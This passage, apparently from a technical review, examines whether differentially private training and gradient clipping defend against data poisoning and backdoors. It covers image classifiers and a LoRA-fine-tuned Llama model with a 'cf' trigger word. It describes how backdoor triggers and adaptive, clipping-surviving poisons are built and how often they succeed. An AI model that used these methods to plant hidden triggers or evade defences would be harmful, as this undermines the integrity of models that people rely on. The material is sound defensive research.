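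Later work has improved the partitions. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses each example to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern. This raised the certified share of test images by up to 3.05% on MNIST and 3.87% on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean accuracy. *Run-Off Election* (2023) reports a further improvement. These gains are modest, and there may not be many more to find. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues, from an unproved conjecture, that Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as any method can. If the conjecture holds, larger radii will have to come mainly from models that need less data.

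### Randomising the data

Rose and Oprea's method also does not need a private learner. It randomises the dataset before training by drawing a random subsample, adding noise to the features of each example, and replacing some labels at random. It adds noise to the test input as well. The owner can train on the randomised data with any algorithm, then repeats the whole procedure and averages the predictions.

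Subsampling alone is enough for a certificate. Suppose each model trains on 500 images drawn with replacement from 50,000, and the attacker has altered 55 of the 50,000. A draw misses all 55 with probability (1 − 55/50,000)^500, or 57.7%, so the poison can influence at most 42.3% of the models. If 90% of the models vote for the leading class and 5% for the runner-up, the poison leaves the leader with at least 47.7% and the runner-up with at most 47.3%, so the prediction cannot change. With 56 altered images, this argument no longer proves that.

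The added noise helps against attackers who can make only small edits. If a poisoned image differs from the original by a few faint pixel changes, noise makes the two hard to tell apart, so a model learns little from the difference even when its sample includes the image. Rose and Oprea describe the attacker with four limits: the number of corrupted examples, the size of the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. They then work out under which combinations of these limits a prediction stays the same.

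To do so, they bound how far the attacker can shift the distribution of randomised datasets, using f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions. The curve that Saxena and colleagues use comes from one member of this family, so the two methods are closely related. Rose and Oprea's method is more flexible, since an owner can change the type of noise or the limits on the attacker and compute a new certificate without a new proof. Their framework reproduces several earlier certificates exactly, including one for plain subsampling. It also gives the first certificates for subsampling combined with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise against attackers who can make only limited changes to features. It covers only attackers who replace examples, not those who insert or delete them.

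The extra noise would probably add little protection against a backdoor like the one in *BadNets*. A bright square and a wrong label are large edits, and noise strong enough to hide them would also hide most of the picture. So subsampling would have to provide most of the protection.

### What a certificate costs

Most of these certificates require hundreds or thousands of training runs. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each certified accuracy they report, and Saxena and colleagues list the same need as a limitation of their method. The runs can be done in parallel and are manageable for a small image classifier, but most developers could not do even ten full training runs of a large language model. Deep Partition Aggregation needs less computation because it splits one dataset among its models, which together process about as much data as a single ordinary model.

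The certificate also applies only to the models' combined vote, so an owner who certifies a prediction and then deploys just one of the models gets a much weaker guarantee. In the first worked example, with 14 poisoned examples at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for a single model is only that it gives the right label with a probability of at least 59%.

With private training, each extra model also weakens the overall privacy guarantee, because it is trained on the same data. Under the basic rule that Xie and colleagues apply, the privacy budgets add up, so a thousand models at ε = 0.63 have a combined ε of 630. When they kept the total down to 10.15 on the aeroplane and bird images, they could still certify against four dishonest participants, but only with 80% confidence. Adding up the budgets doesn't reduce the certified radius, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the runs begin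 and each run responds to it independently. But an owner can't get both a strong certificate and strong privacy from the same set of models.

Finally, the radii are small relative to the datasets. Nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10's training set, and the 30 that tight accounting allows for a clear vote are 0.06%. Even on MNIST, 500 insertions are only 0.8%. Xie and colleagues certified a larger share, four participants out of 200 (2%), but only for the most robust images in an easy two-class task. When k counts examples, an attacker who can poison 1% of the training set exceeds the radii above for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and experiments would have to show whether private training still stops that attacker.

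## Experiments on private training against backdoors

In a 2023 preprint, later published, Razmi and colleagues tested private training against an attacker who poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10's training images. They picked two of the ten classes at random as the base and target classes, pasted a 4 × 4-pixel patch into the corner of some base-class images, and relabelled those images as the target class. The attack succeeds when the model gives the target label to a patched test image from the base class.

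One study compared DP-SGD and PATE with two methods that protect only the privacy of the labels, ALIBI and LP-2ST. ALIBI adds Laplace noise to each training label once, then uses Bayesian inference at every training step to remove part of that noise. LP-2ST trains in two stages and randomly replaces some labels, but in the second stage it chooses replacements only from classes to which the first-stage model assigns a high probability.

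With 10% of the base class poisoned, which comes to 500 images, the researchers looked for the largest ε at which each method kept the attack success rate at or below 1%:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | 89.53% | 2 | 59 s |
| DP-SGD | 88.67% | 2 | 140 s |
| PATE, without noise | 85.02% | none | 220 s |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 | 58 s |

The undefended model had 91.24% accuracy, so DP-SGD stopped the attack at a cost of 2.6 percentage points. Group privacy explains none of this. For 500 examples at ε = 2, it allows the probability of a backdoored model to grow by a factor of e^1000. (The ε values of the label-only methods protect only labels, so they are not comparable with DP-SGD's.)

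The loss in accuracy is small partly because the model did not start from scratch. Razmi and colleagues took a ResNet50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained only a new classification head on the CIFAR-10 images. The poisoned images therefore could not change most of the network's weights. They also trained a small network from scratch on MNIST and report similar trends, but MNIST is much easier.

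### More poison and different settings

These defences weaken as the poisoned share grows. With ε fixed at 1, DP-SGD and both label-only methods stopped the attack almost completely when at most 10% of the base class was poisoned, but they lowered accuracy by about 10%. Above that share, the attack success rate climbed while clean accuracy hardly changed. With half the base class poisoned, LP-2ST at ε = 1 reached 78% accuracy, but 39% of attacks still succeeded.

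Training curves suggest why the defence works. Without privacy noise, the model's loss on poisoned images fell below its loss on clean images within the first few passes through the data, so it learned the patch faster than it learned the pictures. Under DP-SGD at ε = 1, the loss on poisoned images stayed higher than the loss on clean images early in training. Razmi and colleagues therefore suggest stopping private training early, before the model fits the poisoned images.

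The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects the results. The researchers tried RMSProp, which adapts its step size during training, and plain gradient descent with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. More noise lowered both accuracy and attack success in all three setups, though to different degrees. Plain gradient descent resisted the backdoor better than RMSProp but lost slightly more accuracy.

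Changing the clipping bound had less predictable effects. At a fixed noise setting of 5.6, neither accuracy nor attack success rose or fell steadily with the bound, and the pattern differed between the two learning rates. The worst combination was a learning rate of 0.01 with a small clipping bound, where the model seemed to learn the trigger but not the natural images. The researchers guess that such small, noisy steps teach a model very little about what varied photographs have in common, but can still teach it to recognise a striking patch that never changes. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, a badly tuned private run could produce a model that does poorly on everything except the attacker's task.

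An owner would find it hard to avoid such settings, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger. Razmi and colleagues knew the trigger and chose each ε in the table by checking the attack success rate, so their figures are close to the best an owner could hope for. It is also unclear which settings produced these figures, because one table in the preprint lists RMSProp as the DP-SGD optimiser and another lists plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a clipping bound of 2.

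### Votes and random labels

PATE gave the best results when half the base class was poisoned, but it used no noise and so had no privacy guarantee. The researchers set aside 10,000 training images as the public data and divided the other 40,000 among 200 teachers, so each teacher was trained on 200 images. The student was then trained only on public images on which enough teachers agreed. For CIFAR-10, the threshold was 180 of the 200 votes.

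Some of the public images have the patch, and these can teach the student the backdoor if the teachers label them as the target class. A teacher that has seen only a few poisoned images may not have learned the trigger, so the teachers tend to disagree about patched images and the threshold removes them. The threshold also removes other images the teachers disagree about, which is why it improved the student's accuracy as well as its resistance to the backdoor.

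The voting certificates can't explain this result either. If the attacker poisons 500 images, about 400 of them end up in the teachers' data, roughly two per teacher. A certificate like Levine and Feizi's must count every teacher trained on even one poisoned image as controlled by the attacker, and that would be most of them. In practice, two poisoned images per teacher were apparently too few to plant the backdoor in enough teachers.

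Adding noise to PATE's votes made it private but less useful. Enough noise to defeat the attack also sharply reduced accuracy, and at a noise level of 175 the privacy budget was still ε = 4. PATE's success is good evidence that splitting the data and voting helps against backdoors, but little evidence that privacy does.

The label-only methods work for a simpler reason, which is that they can undo the false labels the attack needs on every patched image. Razmi and colleagues suspect that LP-2ST often gives a patched image its true label, which makes it harmless. A patched picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so the first-stage model ranks "cat" and the target class as the two most likely labels, and the replacement step has a good chance of choosing "cat". Making the first-stage predictions more confident raised accuracy, as the researchers expected, but it also lowered attack success,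 which surprised them.

A privacy guarantee that covers only the labels does not protect against an attacker who leaves them unchanged. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor by adding a patch to correctly labelled images of the target class, so that the model learned to associate the patch with that class. With 10% of the class patched, the attack succeeded on 45.6% of patched images from another class.

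### Using private training to find the poison

If a private model fails to learn the poisoned examples, its loss on them stays high and they stand out. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, used this to look for such examples. They inverted four pixels in the corner of some MNIST images and gave each altered image the label of the next digit, so that a 3 was labelled 4. Then they trained a small network with DP-SGD and ranked the training images by loss.

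The detection score in the table below is the area under the precision–recall curve. It is 100 when every poisoned image ranks above every clean one. The private runs use a clipping bound of 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Share poisoned | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, private | Detection score, ordinary | Detection score, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47.85% | 0.25% | 73.0 | 92.2 |
| 1% | 97.12% | 0.28% | 27.0 | 94.9 |
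| 5% | 98.1% | 0.39% | 14.9 | 95.3 |

Under ordinary training, the poison becomes harder to find as the attacker adds more of it, because the model learns it better. Under private training, the detection score stayed above 90, but clean accuracy fell from about 99% to between 97.3% and 97.7%. An owner could avoid this loss by deleting the suspicious images and training an ordinary model on the rest, though Du and colleagues do not report trying this. In their experience, private training could take up to 80 times as long as ordinary training per pass through the data.

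The noise in these runs was too weak to protect privacy. At σ = 0.1, a single example's clipped gradient can be ten times as large as the typical noise in any one coordinate. Runs with clipping and no noise kept attack success just as low, which supports the view that clipping provides the defence against backdoors.

Du and colleagues also prove a theorem about the gap between a private model's loss on outliers and its loss on normal data. The guaranteed gap is reduced by a penalty that includes the term e^(cε) − 1, where c is the number of outliers in the training set. Losses in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so with 300 outliers (0.5% of MNIST) it guarantees nothing unless ε is close to 0.001, although the experiment succeeded with ε far outside that range.

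The theorem correctly predicts that the right amount of noise depends on how much of the data is contaminated. Du and colleagues showed this with a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, trained on handwritten digits with some printed letters mixed in. Noise of σ = 10 raised the detection score from 72.2 to 97.1 when letters made up 10% of the data, but lowered it from 99.9 to 90.2 when they made up only 0.1%. A model owner who doesn't know how much contamination to expect therefore can't choose the best noise level in advance, although a little noise helped in most cases.

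The overall percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attack's strength. DP-SGD held off 3,000 poisoned images in Du and colleagues' experiment, 5% of the data, but Razmi and colleagues' attack recovered with the same overall share. Razmi and colleagues' attacker concentrated the poison in one class, until half of that class carried the patch and a single false label. Du and colleagues' attack was harder because it spread the poison across ten classes, each with a different false label, so the model had to recognise the digit and the trigger together.

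### Text classifiers

Backdoors in text usually use a word or phrase as the trigger. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, proposed private training as a general defence for text classifiers because existing defences only addressed particular attacks. They report that it mitigates or even eliminates poisoning attacks with little loss of accuracy.

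A more recent test supports this for small attacks and contradicts it for large ones. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random position in some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences the target label. Each attack success rate below is an average over five runs:

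| Poisoned sentences | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

A model trained on clean data had 95.8% accuracy. Private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. Against an attacker with 67 sentences, ε = 8 gave nearly the same protection as ε = 1, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Against an attacker with 3,367 sentences, 5% of the data, neither privacy budget helped.

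Part of the small difference between the two budgets may come from a bias in the model's predictions rather than from protection. At ε = 1 with 67 poisoned sentences, the model got about 10% of ordinary test sentences wrong, yet it gave the target label to only 2% of the triggered ones. It was probably biased towards the other label, which lowers the attack success rate whether or not the model has learned the trigger.

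Waheed and colleagues say that the pattern follows the group-privacy bound, which weakens as the number of poisoned examples, k, grows. The attack did succeed much more often as k grew, but ε made hardly any difference, and the bound fits the results poorly. At ε = 1, it already allows 67 poisoned sentences to multiply the attacker's chances by e^67. If the outcome depended on the product kε, 67 sentences at ε = 8 should have worked about as well as 536 at ε = 1. But the attack with 67 sentences at ε = 8 succeeded 3.6% of the time, while the attack with 673 sentences at ε = 1 succeeded about half the time.

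Researchers who test privately trained language models for memorisation have seen something similar. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) planted unique strings in the fine-tuning data and tried to make the models reproduce them. It recovered none from the privately trained models, even when a string appeared 50 times. Results differed little between ε = 3, 5 and 8, and far more between ordinary and private training. Reciting a string is a different task from responding to a trigger, but in both cases the protection was much better than ε would suggest.

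A filter can beat private training when the trigger is an odd string such as "cf". Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a defence that deletes words that are improbable in context according to a language model. It removed "cf" from every triggered test sentence and kept attack success between 6.8% and 8.3% at every level of poisoning, but lowered accuracy by about two points. Private training did better than ONION against 67 poisoned sentences and much worse against 673 or more. Because private training doesn't rely on the trigger looking strange, an ordinary phrase would presumably weaken ONION more than DP-SGD.

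Private training reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, but the loss may be larger on harder tasks. Choosing between two labels is easy for a pretrained language model. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the larger Llama-3.1-8B with DP-SGD, to prevent extraction of its training data, reduced accuracy on mathematics by between 67.1% and 91.4%.

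### Mixing images

DP-SGD limits an example's influence on each training step. Borgnia and colleagues limited this influence by blending the images before training on them. In mixup, each training image is the average of k images, and its label is the average of their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights the two labels by area. Developers already used both techniques to improve accuracy.

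The researchers first tried these techniques without noise, against their backdoor with correctly labelled images on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over 20 runs with different pairs of classes:

| Training | Accuracy, 10% of target class patched | Attack success | Accuracy, whole target class patched | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 45.6% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 94.4% | 23.9% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
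| CutMix | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.2% | 14.1% |

CutMix nearly removed the backdoor and also raised accuracy, which no form of private training in these experiments did. Borgnia and colleagues attribute this to CutMix often showing the model part of a target-class image without the patch, so the model has to learn what the class looks like. Mixup only fades the patch, and it failed when every image in the target class had one.

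To turn mixing into a private method, DP-InstaHide averages k images and adds Laplace noise of scale σ to every pixel. Each image makes up only 1/k of the mixture, so the noise has less to hide, and each image enters a given mixture with probability k/n, where n is the size of the dataset. For T mixtures, when k is much smaller than n, the guarantee works out as

ε = T · ln(1 − k/n + (k/n) · e^(1/(kσ))) ≤ T/(kσ).

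With 50,000 images, 50,000 mixtures and σ = 16/255, a noise level that the researchers used, mixing with k = 4 lowers the formula's ε from about 256,000 to about 210. That is still too high to give useful protection, even against one poisoned image. The real ε is also higher, because the theorem assumes that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1. For CIFAR-10 images with values between 0 and 1, they can add up to 3,072.

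Borgnia and colleagues found that the theory predicted the defence's success "surprisingly well", meaning that more mixing and more noise lowered both the calculated ε and the measured attack success. This link helps in choosing settings, but the privacy guarantee can't be the reason the attacks failed.

### Attackers who know the defence

The attackers in Razmi and colleagues' tests, and in those of Du and Waheed, used the same trigger against private training as against ordinary training. Borgnia and colleagues are the exception, because they also measured what happens when the attacker prepares for the defence. They used gradient matching, an attack that makes faint changes to 1% of the training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. The attacker doesn't change any labels and needs no trigger. An adaptive attacker designs these changes with the defender's mixing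 technique in mind:

| Defence | Success of an unprepared attacker | Success of an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 73% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% |
| MaxUp | 5% | 20% |

MaxUp creates several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so small differences are weak evidence, and CutMix may seem to do better against the stronger attacker only by chance. The rise from 5% to 55% for mixup of four images is too large to dismiss as chance. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 16/255 to MaxUp stopped the adaptive attack completely, although the privacy theorem covers only mixup.

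In the same study, the unprepared attacker succeeded 86% of the time against a version of DP-SGD. This is weak evidence against private training, because the researchers clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole, which doesn't limit the influence of any single example. That limit is the defining property of DP-SGD. They clipped whole batches because their network used batch normalisation, which makes each example's output depend on the others in the batch.

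None of these studies included an attack designed specifically against properly implemented DP-SGD. An attacker who expected DP-SGD could give each class its own trigger, or craft examples whose gradients are short enough to escape clipping and all point the same way. The image backdoors were also simple, nearly all of them small fixed patches on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Private training often worked well against these backdoors even where the theory offered no protection, but the jump from 5% to 55% for mixup is a reason not to assume that private training would work against an attacker who expected it.

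## The view that clipping, and not privacy, does the protecting

In experiments, DP-SGD has given more protection than its privacy guarantee can explain. It withstood 500 poisoned images at ε = 2, but ε would have to be 0.002 for group privacy to ensure that so many images multiply the attacker's chances by no more than e. Tighter accounting doesn't explain the difference either. If the noise over a whole run acts like ordinary Gaussian noise, then at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ one image can shift the outcome by about half a standard deviation. Just ten images, rather than the 500 used, could then raise an attack's chance of success from 1% to 99%.

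Oprea and Jagielski argue that differential privacy does not in itself defend against poisoning. When private training resists an attack, they credit a robust component of the method, which in DP-SGD would be clipping. Private methods often have such a component because they must add noise in proportion to the most that one record could change the result, so designers try to reduce that maximum first. For instance, a statistician publishing a private average can drop the largest and smallest values before averaging. No single record can then move the average far, so a little noise is enough. Dropping the extremes would limit the effect of a false record even without the noise. PATE fits this account, since it resisted backdoors best with its noise switched off.

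### Vulnerability and friendly fire

Oprea and Jagielski judge a defence by two measures. The first, vulnerability, concerns the attacker's target, a test example that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Let L be a model's expected loss on that target. Then

vulnerability = [L(defended, poisoned) − L(ordinary, clean)] / [L(ordinary, poisoned) − L(ordinary, clean)],

where the words in brackets give the training method and the data. The denominator is the damage that the poison does to an undefended model. A score of 0 means that the defended model does as well on the target as an ordinary model that never saw the poison. A score of 1 means that the defence made no difference, and above 1 the owner would have been better off without it.

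Friendly fire is the harm the defence does to other examples. Oprea and Jagielski define it as the probability that the defence raises the loss on an example by more than a chosen threshold.

### Privacy without clipping

Testing privacy on its own required a private training method that doesn't clip gradients. The experiment used objective perturbation, one of the two methods that Ma and colleagues had attacked, because it approaches ordinary training as ε grows. It trained logistic regression on two tasks, telling handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST and classifying the artificial points from Ma and colleagues' experiments, rescaled to lie on a circle. The attack was a crude one that replaced five training examples with mislabelled copies of the target. It was run on one target at a time (100 targets according to the main text, 20 according to the appendix).

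| Task | ε | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Median friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 0.19 |
| Artificial points | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 | 0.31 |
| Artificial points | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| Artificial points | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 | 0.03 |

Every median is above 1, and both measures get worse as privacy gets stricter. In each row, at least three quarters of the targets scored above 1, meaning the private model did worse on them than an undefended model did.

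The examples that are easiest to poison also tend to be the ones that private training gets wrong. Oprea and Jagielski compared how much one poisoned copy of an example damaged an ordinary model with how often private models classified that example correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the artificial points and −0.83 on MNIST.

### What the score mixes together

Because the baseline is a model trained without privacy, the numerator of the vulnerability score includes both the loss that the poison adds to the private model and the loss that private training would have added anyway on clean data. Suppose an attack raises the ordinary model's loss on a target from 0.01 to 0.03, while the private model's loss is 0.5 with or without the poison. The private model's vulnerability score is then 0.49/0.02, or 24.5, even though the poison has no effect on its loss.

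Something like this probably happened on MNIST. Five wrong labels among roughly 11,500 images barely harm an ordinary model, so the denominator is small and any accuracy lost to privacy inflates the score. The friendly-fire figures, which come from models trained without poison, show that privacy reduced accuracy substantially. At ε = 0.5, it raised the loss on the median example by more than 0.1 in 37% of runs. The artificial dataset is far smaller, so five poisoned points should harm an ordinary model more, and the scores there are indeed much lower. Oprea and Jagielski don't report the private models' loss on the targets without poison, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the 27.28 the attacker caused.

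The theorem of Ma and colleagues compares a private model trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data. For five changed examples at ε = 0.5, it limits the poisoned model's expected loss on the target to e^2.5, or about 12.2, times the clean model's. If the clean model's loss is already high, the bound can hold even when the vulnerability score is enormous, so the two results don't conflict.

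Oprea and Jagielski think the theorem is useful to someone who has to train privately anyway, perhaps because of regulation, and wants to know how robust the model will be. Their own metric is for someone deciding whether to adopt private training for security. They argue that, for that person, a misclassified example is equally bad whether poisoning or private training caused it.

That is a fair way to choose a defence, but we can learn little from it about planted behaviour. A mistake that the private model would have made on clean data gives the attacker no control. The scores also measure loss rather than the predicted label. A two-class model mislabels an example only when its loss on that example passes 0.69, so a target whose loss rises from 0.01 to 0.5 still gets the right label.

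### Clipping without noise

Oprea and Jagielski then switched off DP-SGD's noise and kept only the clipping, again on MNIST. The ordinary model for this test had 95.7% accuracy:

| Clipping bound | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Targets with vulnerability below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | 25% at most |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |

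They conclude that clipping is often successful, and far more so than objective perturbation. Clipping also did little harm elsewhere. Median friendly fire was zero at three of the four bounds and 0.03 at the other, even when the threshold was 0.01 instead of 0.1.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the test used only 20 targets. Clipping helped on 9, 12 and 10 of them at the three looser bounds, which is about what chance would give. The comparison with objective perturbation is also rough, because the ordinary model in that experiment had a rounded accuracy of 100% and the scores are relative to a different baseline. The accuracy problem returns at the tightest bound, where clipping lowered accuracy by nearly eight percentage points and vulnerability rose to 5.67. The clipping view has better support from Du and colleagues' runs, in which clipping without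 noise kept out a backdoor as well as private training did.

### The length and direction of poisoned gradients

A year earlier, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, had investigated why clipping might work. They compared the gradients of poisoned and clean examples during training on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. In one test they laid images of coats over images of dresses and kept the label "dress". The gradients of these images were longer than those of clean images and pointed in roughly the opposite direction, and both differences became steadier as the coat became more visible.

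In the other test they put a white square in the corner of 1% of the images and labelled them all "coat", as in an ordinary backdoor. The gradients from these images were also much longer at first, but the difference shrank as training went on, because the model could learn the square without unlearning much about clothes. Clipping would therefore mostly hold back a backdoor early in training, before the model has fitted it.

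Hong and colleagues use the name gradient shaping for any defence that limits the length of gradients and evens out their direction before they update the model. They tried DP-SGD as a ready-made way to do this and did not track ε. Some of their noise settings were as low as one ten-millionth, which is far too little to protect privacy.

In their first targeted attack, the attacker added a single poisoned image or record when the owner retrained an existing model. The poison was correctly labelled and altered too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker could try up to 100 candidate poisons for each target, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked. The table gives the share of targets on which the attack succeeded. Purchase-100 is a set of shopping records that a model sorts into 100 types of customer.

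| Data and model | Ordinary training | Clipping alone | Clipping with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 46.6% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, image network | 50.0% | 21.0% | 21.2% |

Clipping provided nearly all the protection here. Noise still helped somewhat on CIFAR-10, where the clipped model without noise lost 48% of its accuracy and the one with noise lost only 15%. On FashionMNIST, clipping alone reduced the attack's success rate to 1.3%, and a looser clipping bound with noise reduced it to zero.

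When the attacker could add several poisons, clipping alone stopped very few attacks. On Purchase-100, the attack still succeeded on more than 94% of targets at every clipping bound, although the average number of poisons it needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43 as the bound tightened from 8 to 0.1. This is expected, because clipped gradients that point in the same direction still add up. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 cut the success rate to 7.1% and raised the average number of poisons needed to 27.5. The noise also cut the model's accuracy by about three quarters, which makes the defence useless in practice.

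Hong and colleagues also tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. Against randomly flipped labels, with poison equal to 40% of the clean data, a clipping bound of 4 reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise made things worse. Clipping failed against a stronger attack designed by Steinhardt and colleagues. With a bound of 2, the loss of accuracy grew from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack used 4,320 poisons but only three distinct images, one of which appeared 3,970 times. The model fitted these copies first and only then adjusted slightly to the clean data. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, presumably because an owner who looked at the data would notice thousands of copies. An attacker might get a similar effect less conspicuously with images that look different but change the model in the same way.

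One result from Hong and colleagues doesn't fit the clipping view neatly. They trained a model on clean data with DP-SGD, then retrained it without clipping or noise on data that included a single poisoned example. The attack succeeded on 13 of 78 targets, compared with 34 of 73 when the original model had also been trained without clipping or noise. Clipping could not have shortened the poisoned example's gradient, because the retraining didn't use clipping. They suggest that the privately trained model was more confident near the boundary between classes, so a poisoned example had to push it further, but they checked this only on a toy dataset with two features.

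Later backdoor tests also suggest that the noise contributes more to the protection than Oprea and Jagielski think. Razmi and colleagues found that more noise lowered attack success with the clipping bound fixed at 1.2, so clipping at that bound evidently did not provide all the protection. However, *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) reports that poisons built with an image generator kept a high success rate against several defences, including DP-SGD.

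### An attack built to survive clipping

Attacks designed without accounting for clipping can't show how well clipping protects against an attacker who expects it. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) designed an attack that accounts for clipping, though their purpose was to measure privacy.

Their method runs group privacy backwards. If δ = 0 and some outcome has probability p₀ with k poisoned examples and p₁ without them, ε must be at least

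ln(p₀/p₁) / k.

An auditor trains 500 models on each version of the data, counts how often the outcome occurs, and allows for sampling error. This gives a lower limit on the true ε, while the privacy proof gives an upper limit. With that many models and 99% confidence, the audit can show only that ε is at least 4.54, even if the outcome occurs in every model trained on one version and in none trained on the other.

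Jagielski and colleagues first tried an ordinary backdoor, a white square on pictures of T-shirts and trousers. Clipping alone was effective against this attack. Training with clipping but no noise has no privacy guarantee, so the upper limit on ε is infinite, yet the ε they measured with the backdoor was at most 0.11.

An ordinary backdoor depends on long gradients, which clipping shortens. The new attack places the poison in the direction in which the training inputs vary least. Clean examples barely move the model in that direction, so even a clipped gradient from the poison has a noticeable effect. Jagielski and colleagues scaled the poisoned input to a normal size, gave it the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and inserted one, two, four or eight copies.

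On Purchase-100, with a small neural network and a proven ε of 4, the attack detected an ε of 0.46. That is 8.7 times below the bound but about 12 times above what the best earlier kind of test, which tries to guess whether an example was in the training data, had detected. The clothing pictures show how noise, clipping and the model's starting weights each affected the result:

| Proven ε | Detected ε, fixed start, bound 1 | Detected ε, random start, bound 0.5 | Detected ε, random start, bound 2 |
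|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| none (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The column for fixed starting weights counts against the clipping view. Without noise, the auditor could tell poisoned models from clean ones perfectly, so clipping alone gave no protection against detection. The auditor's ability to tell them apart fell steadily as Jagielski and colleagues added noise, so noise does protect against an attacker who has planned for clipping.

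When the starting weights were random, as is normal practice, the detected effect depended more on the clipping bound than on the noise. At a proven ε of 4, the effect was almost seven times larger with a bound of 2 than with a bound of 0.5. The privacy proof doesn't reflect this difference because DP-SGD scales its noise to the clipping bound, so the bound cancels out of the calculation and both runs get the same ε. Training accuracy was between 96% and 98% in every run, so an owner who looked only at accuracy and ε would have no reason to prefer one bound to the other.

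These figures measure whether the poison had a detectable effect on the model, which is easier to achieve than a planted behaviour. The auditor only has to detect a shift in the model's output on the poisoned input, whereas a backdoor has to change the final label on new inputs that carry the trigger.

### How far the gap has closed

The detected ε could be lower than the proven ε because the proof is pessimistic or because the attacks were weak. Later audits suggest that the attacks were weak. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) cites an earlier audit on CIFAR-10 that detected an ε below 1 when the proven value was 8. Its own method detects an ε close to the proven value when the auditor can see every intermediate model and insert any gradient. Those are strong assumptions, but *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024)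 gets close to the proven value without access to the intermediate models.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* and find that audits have come within about 30% of the proven ε under a broad range of assumptions about the auditor. So in the worst case, a single planted example can leave nearly as strong a trace as the guarantee allows. If simple backdoors fail against a DP-SGD run, its owner still can't assume that the true ε is far below the published one.

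Modi and colleagues change the observed effect without changing the privacy guarantee. They add a filter to DP-SGD that periodically scores each training example, for instance by gradient length or by how far the model's prediction is from the label, and drops the highest-scoring examples in each class. Older poison filters compare examples with statistics of the whole dataset, and tend to fail when less than about 1% of the data is poisoned. The new filter scores each example using only that example and the privately trained model. They prove that two datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one record after filtering, so the filter leaves the proven ε unchanged.

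In their main tests, they planted an image and examined only the finished model. The detected ε fell to nearly zero with a negligible loss of accuracy. When they designed planted images to get past the filter, the detected ε was still lower than without the filter. They don't claim to have shown that the true ε is near zero, since current audits may miss something that a better test would detect.

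Their result concerns single planted examples. A large backdoor might be harder to filter, because the scores pick out examples that the model still fits badly. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the gradients of the patched images stopped standing out once the model had learned the patch, so a filter applied after that could miss them.

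## Federated learning, where the attacker may skip the noise or hide in it

In the experiments so far, one honest trainer held all the data and could clip every gradient. In each round of federated learning, a selection of participants train the current model on their own data, and the server averages the updates they send back. A dishonest participant doesn't need to poison any data, because it can send the server any update it chooses. In a plain average, one very large update can outweigh all the others.

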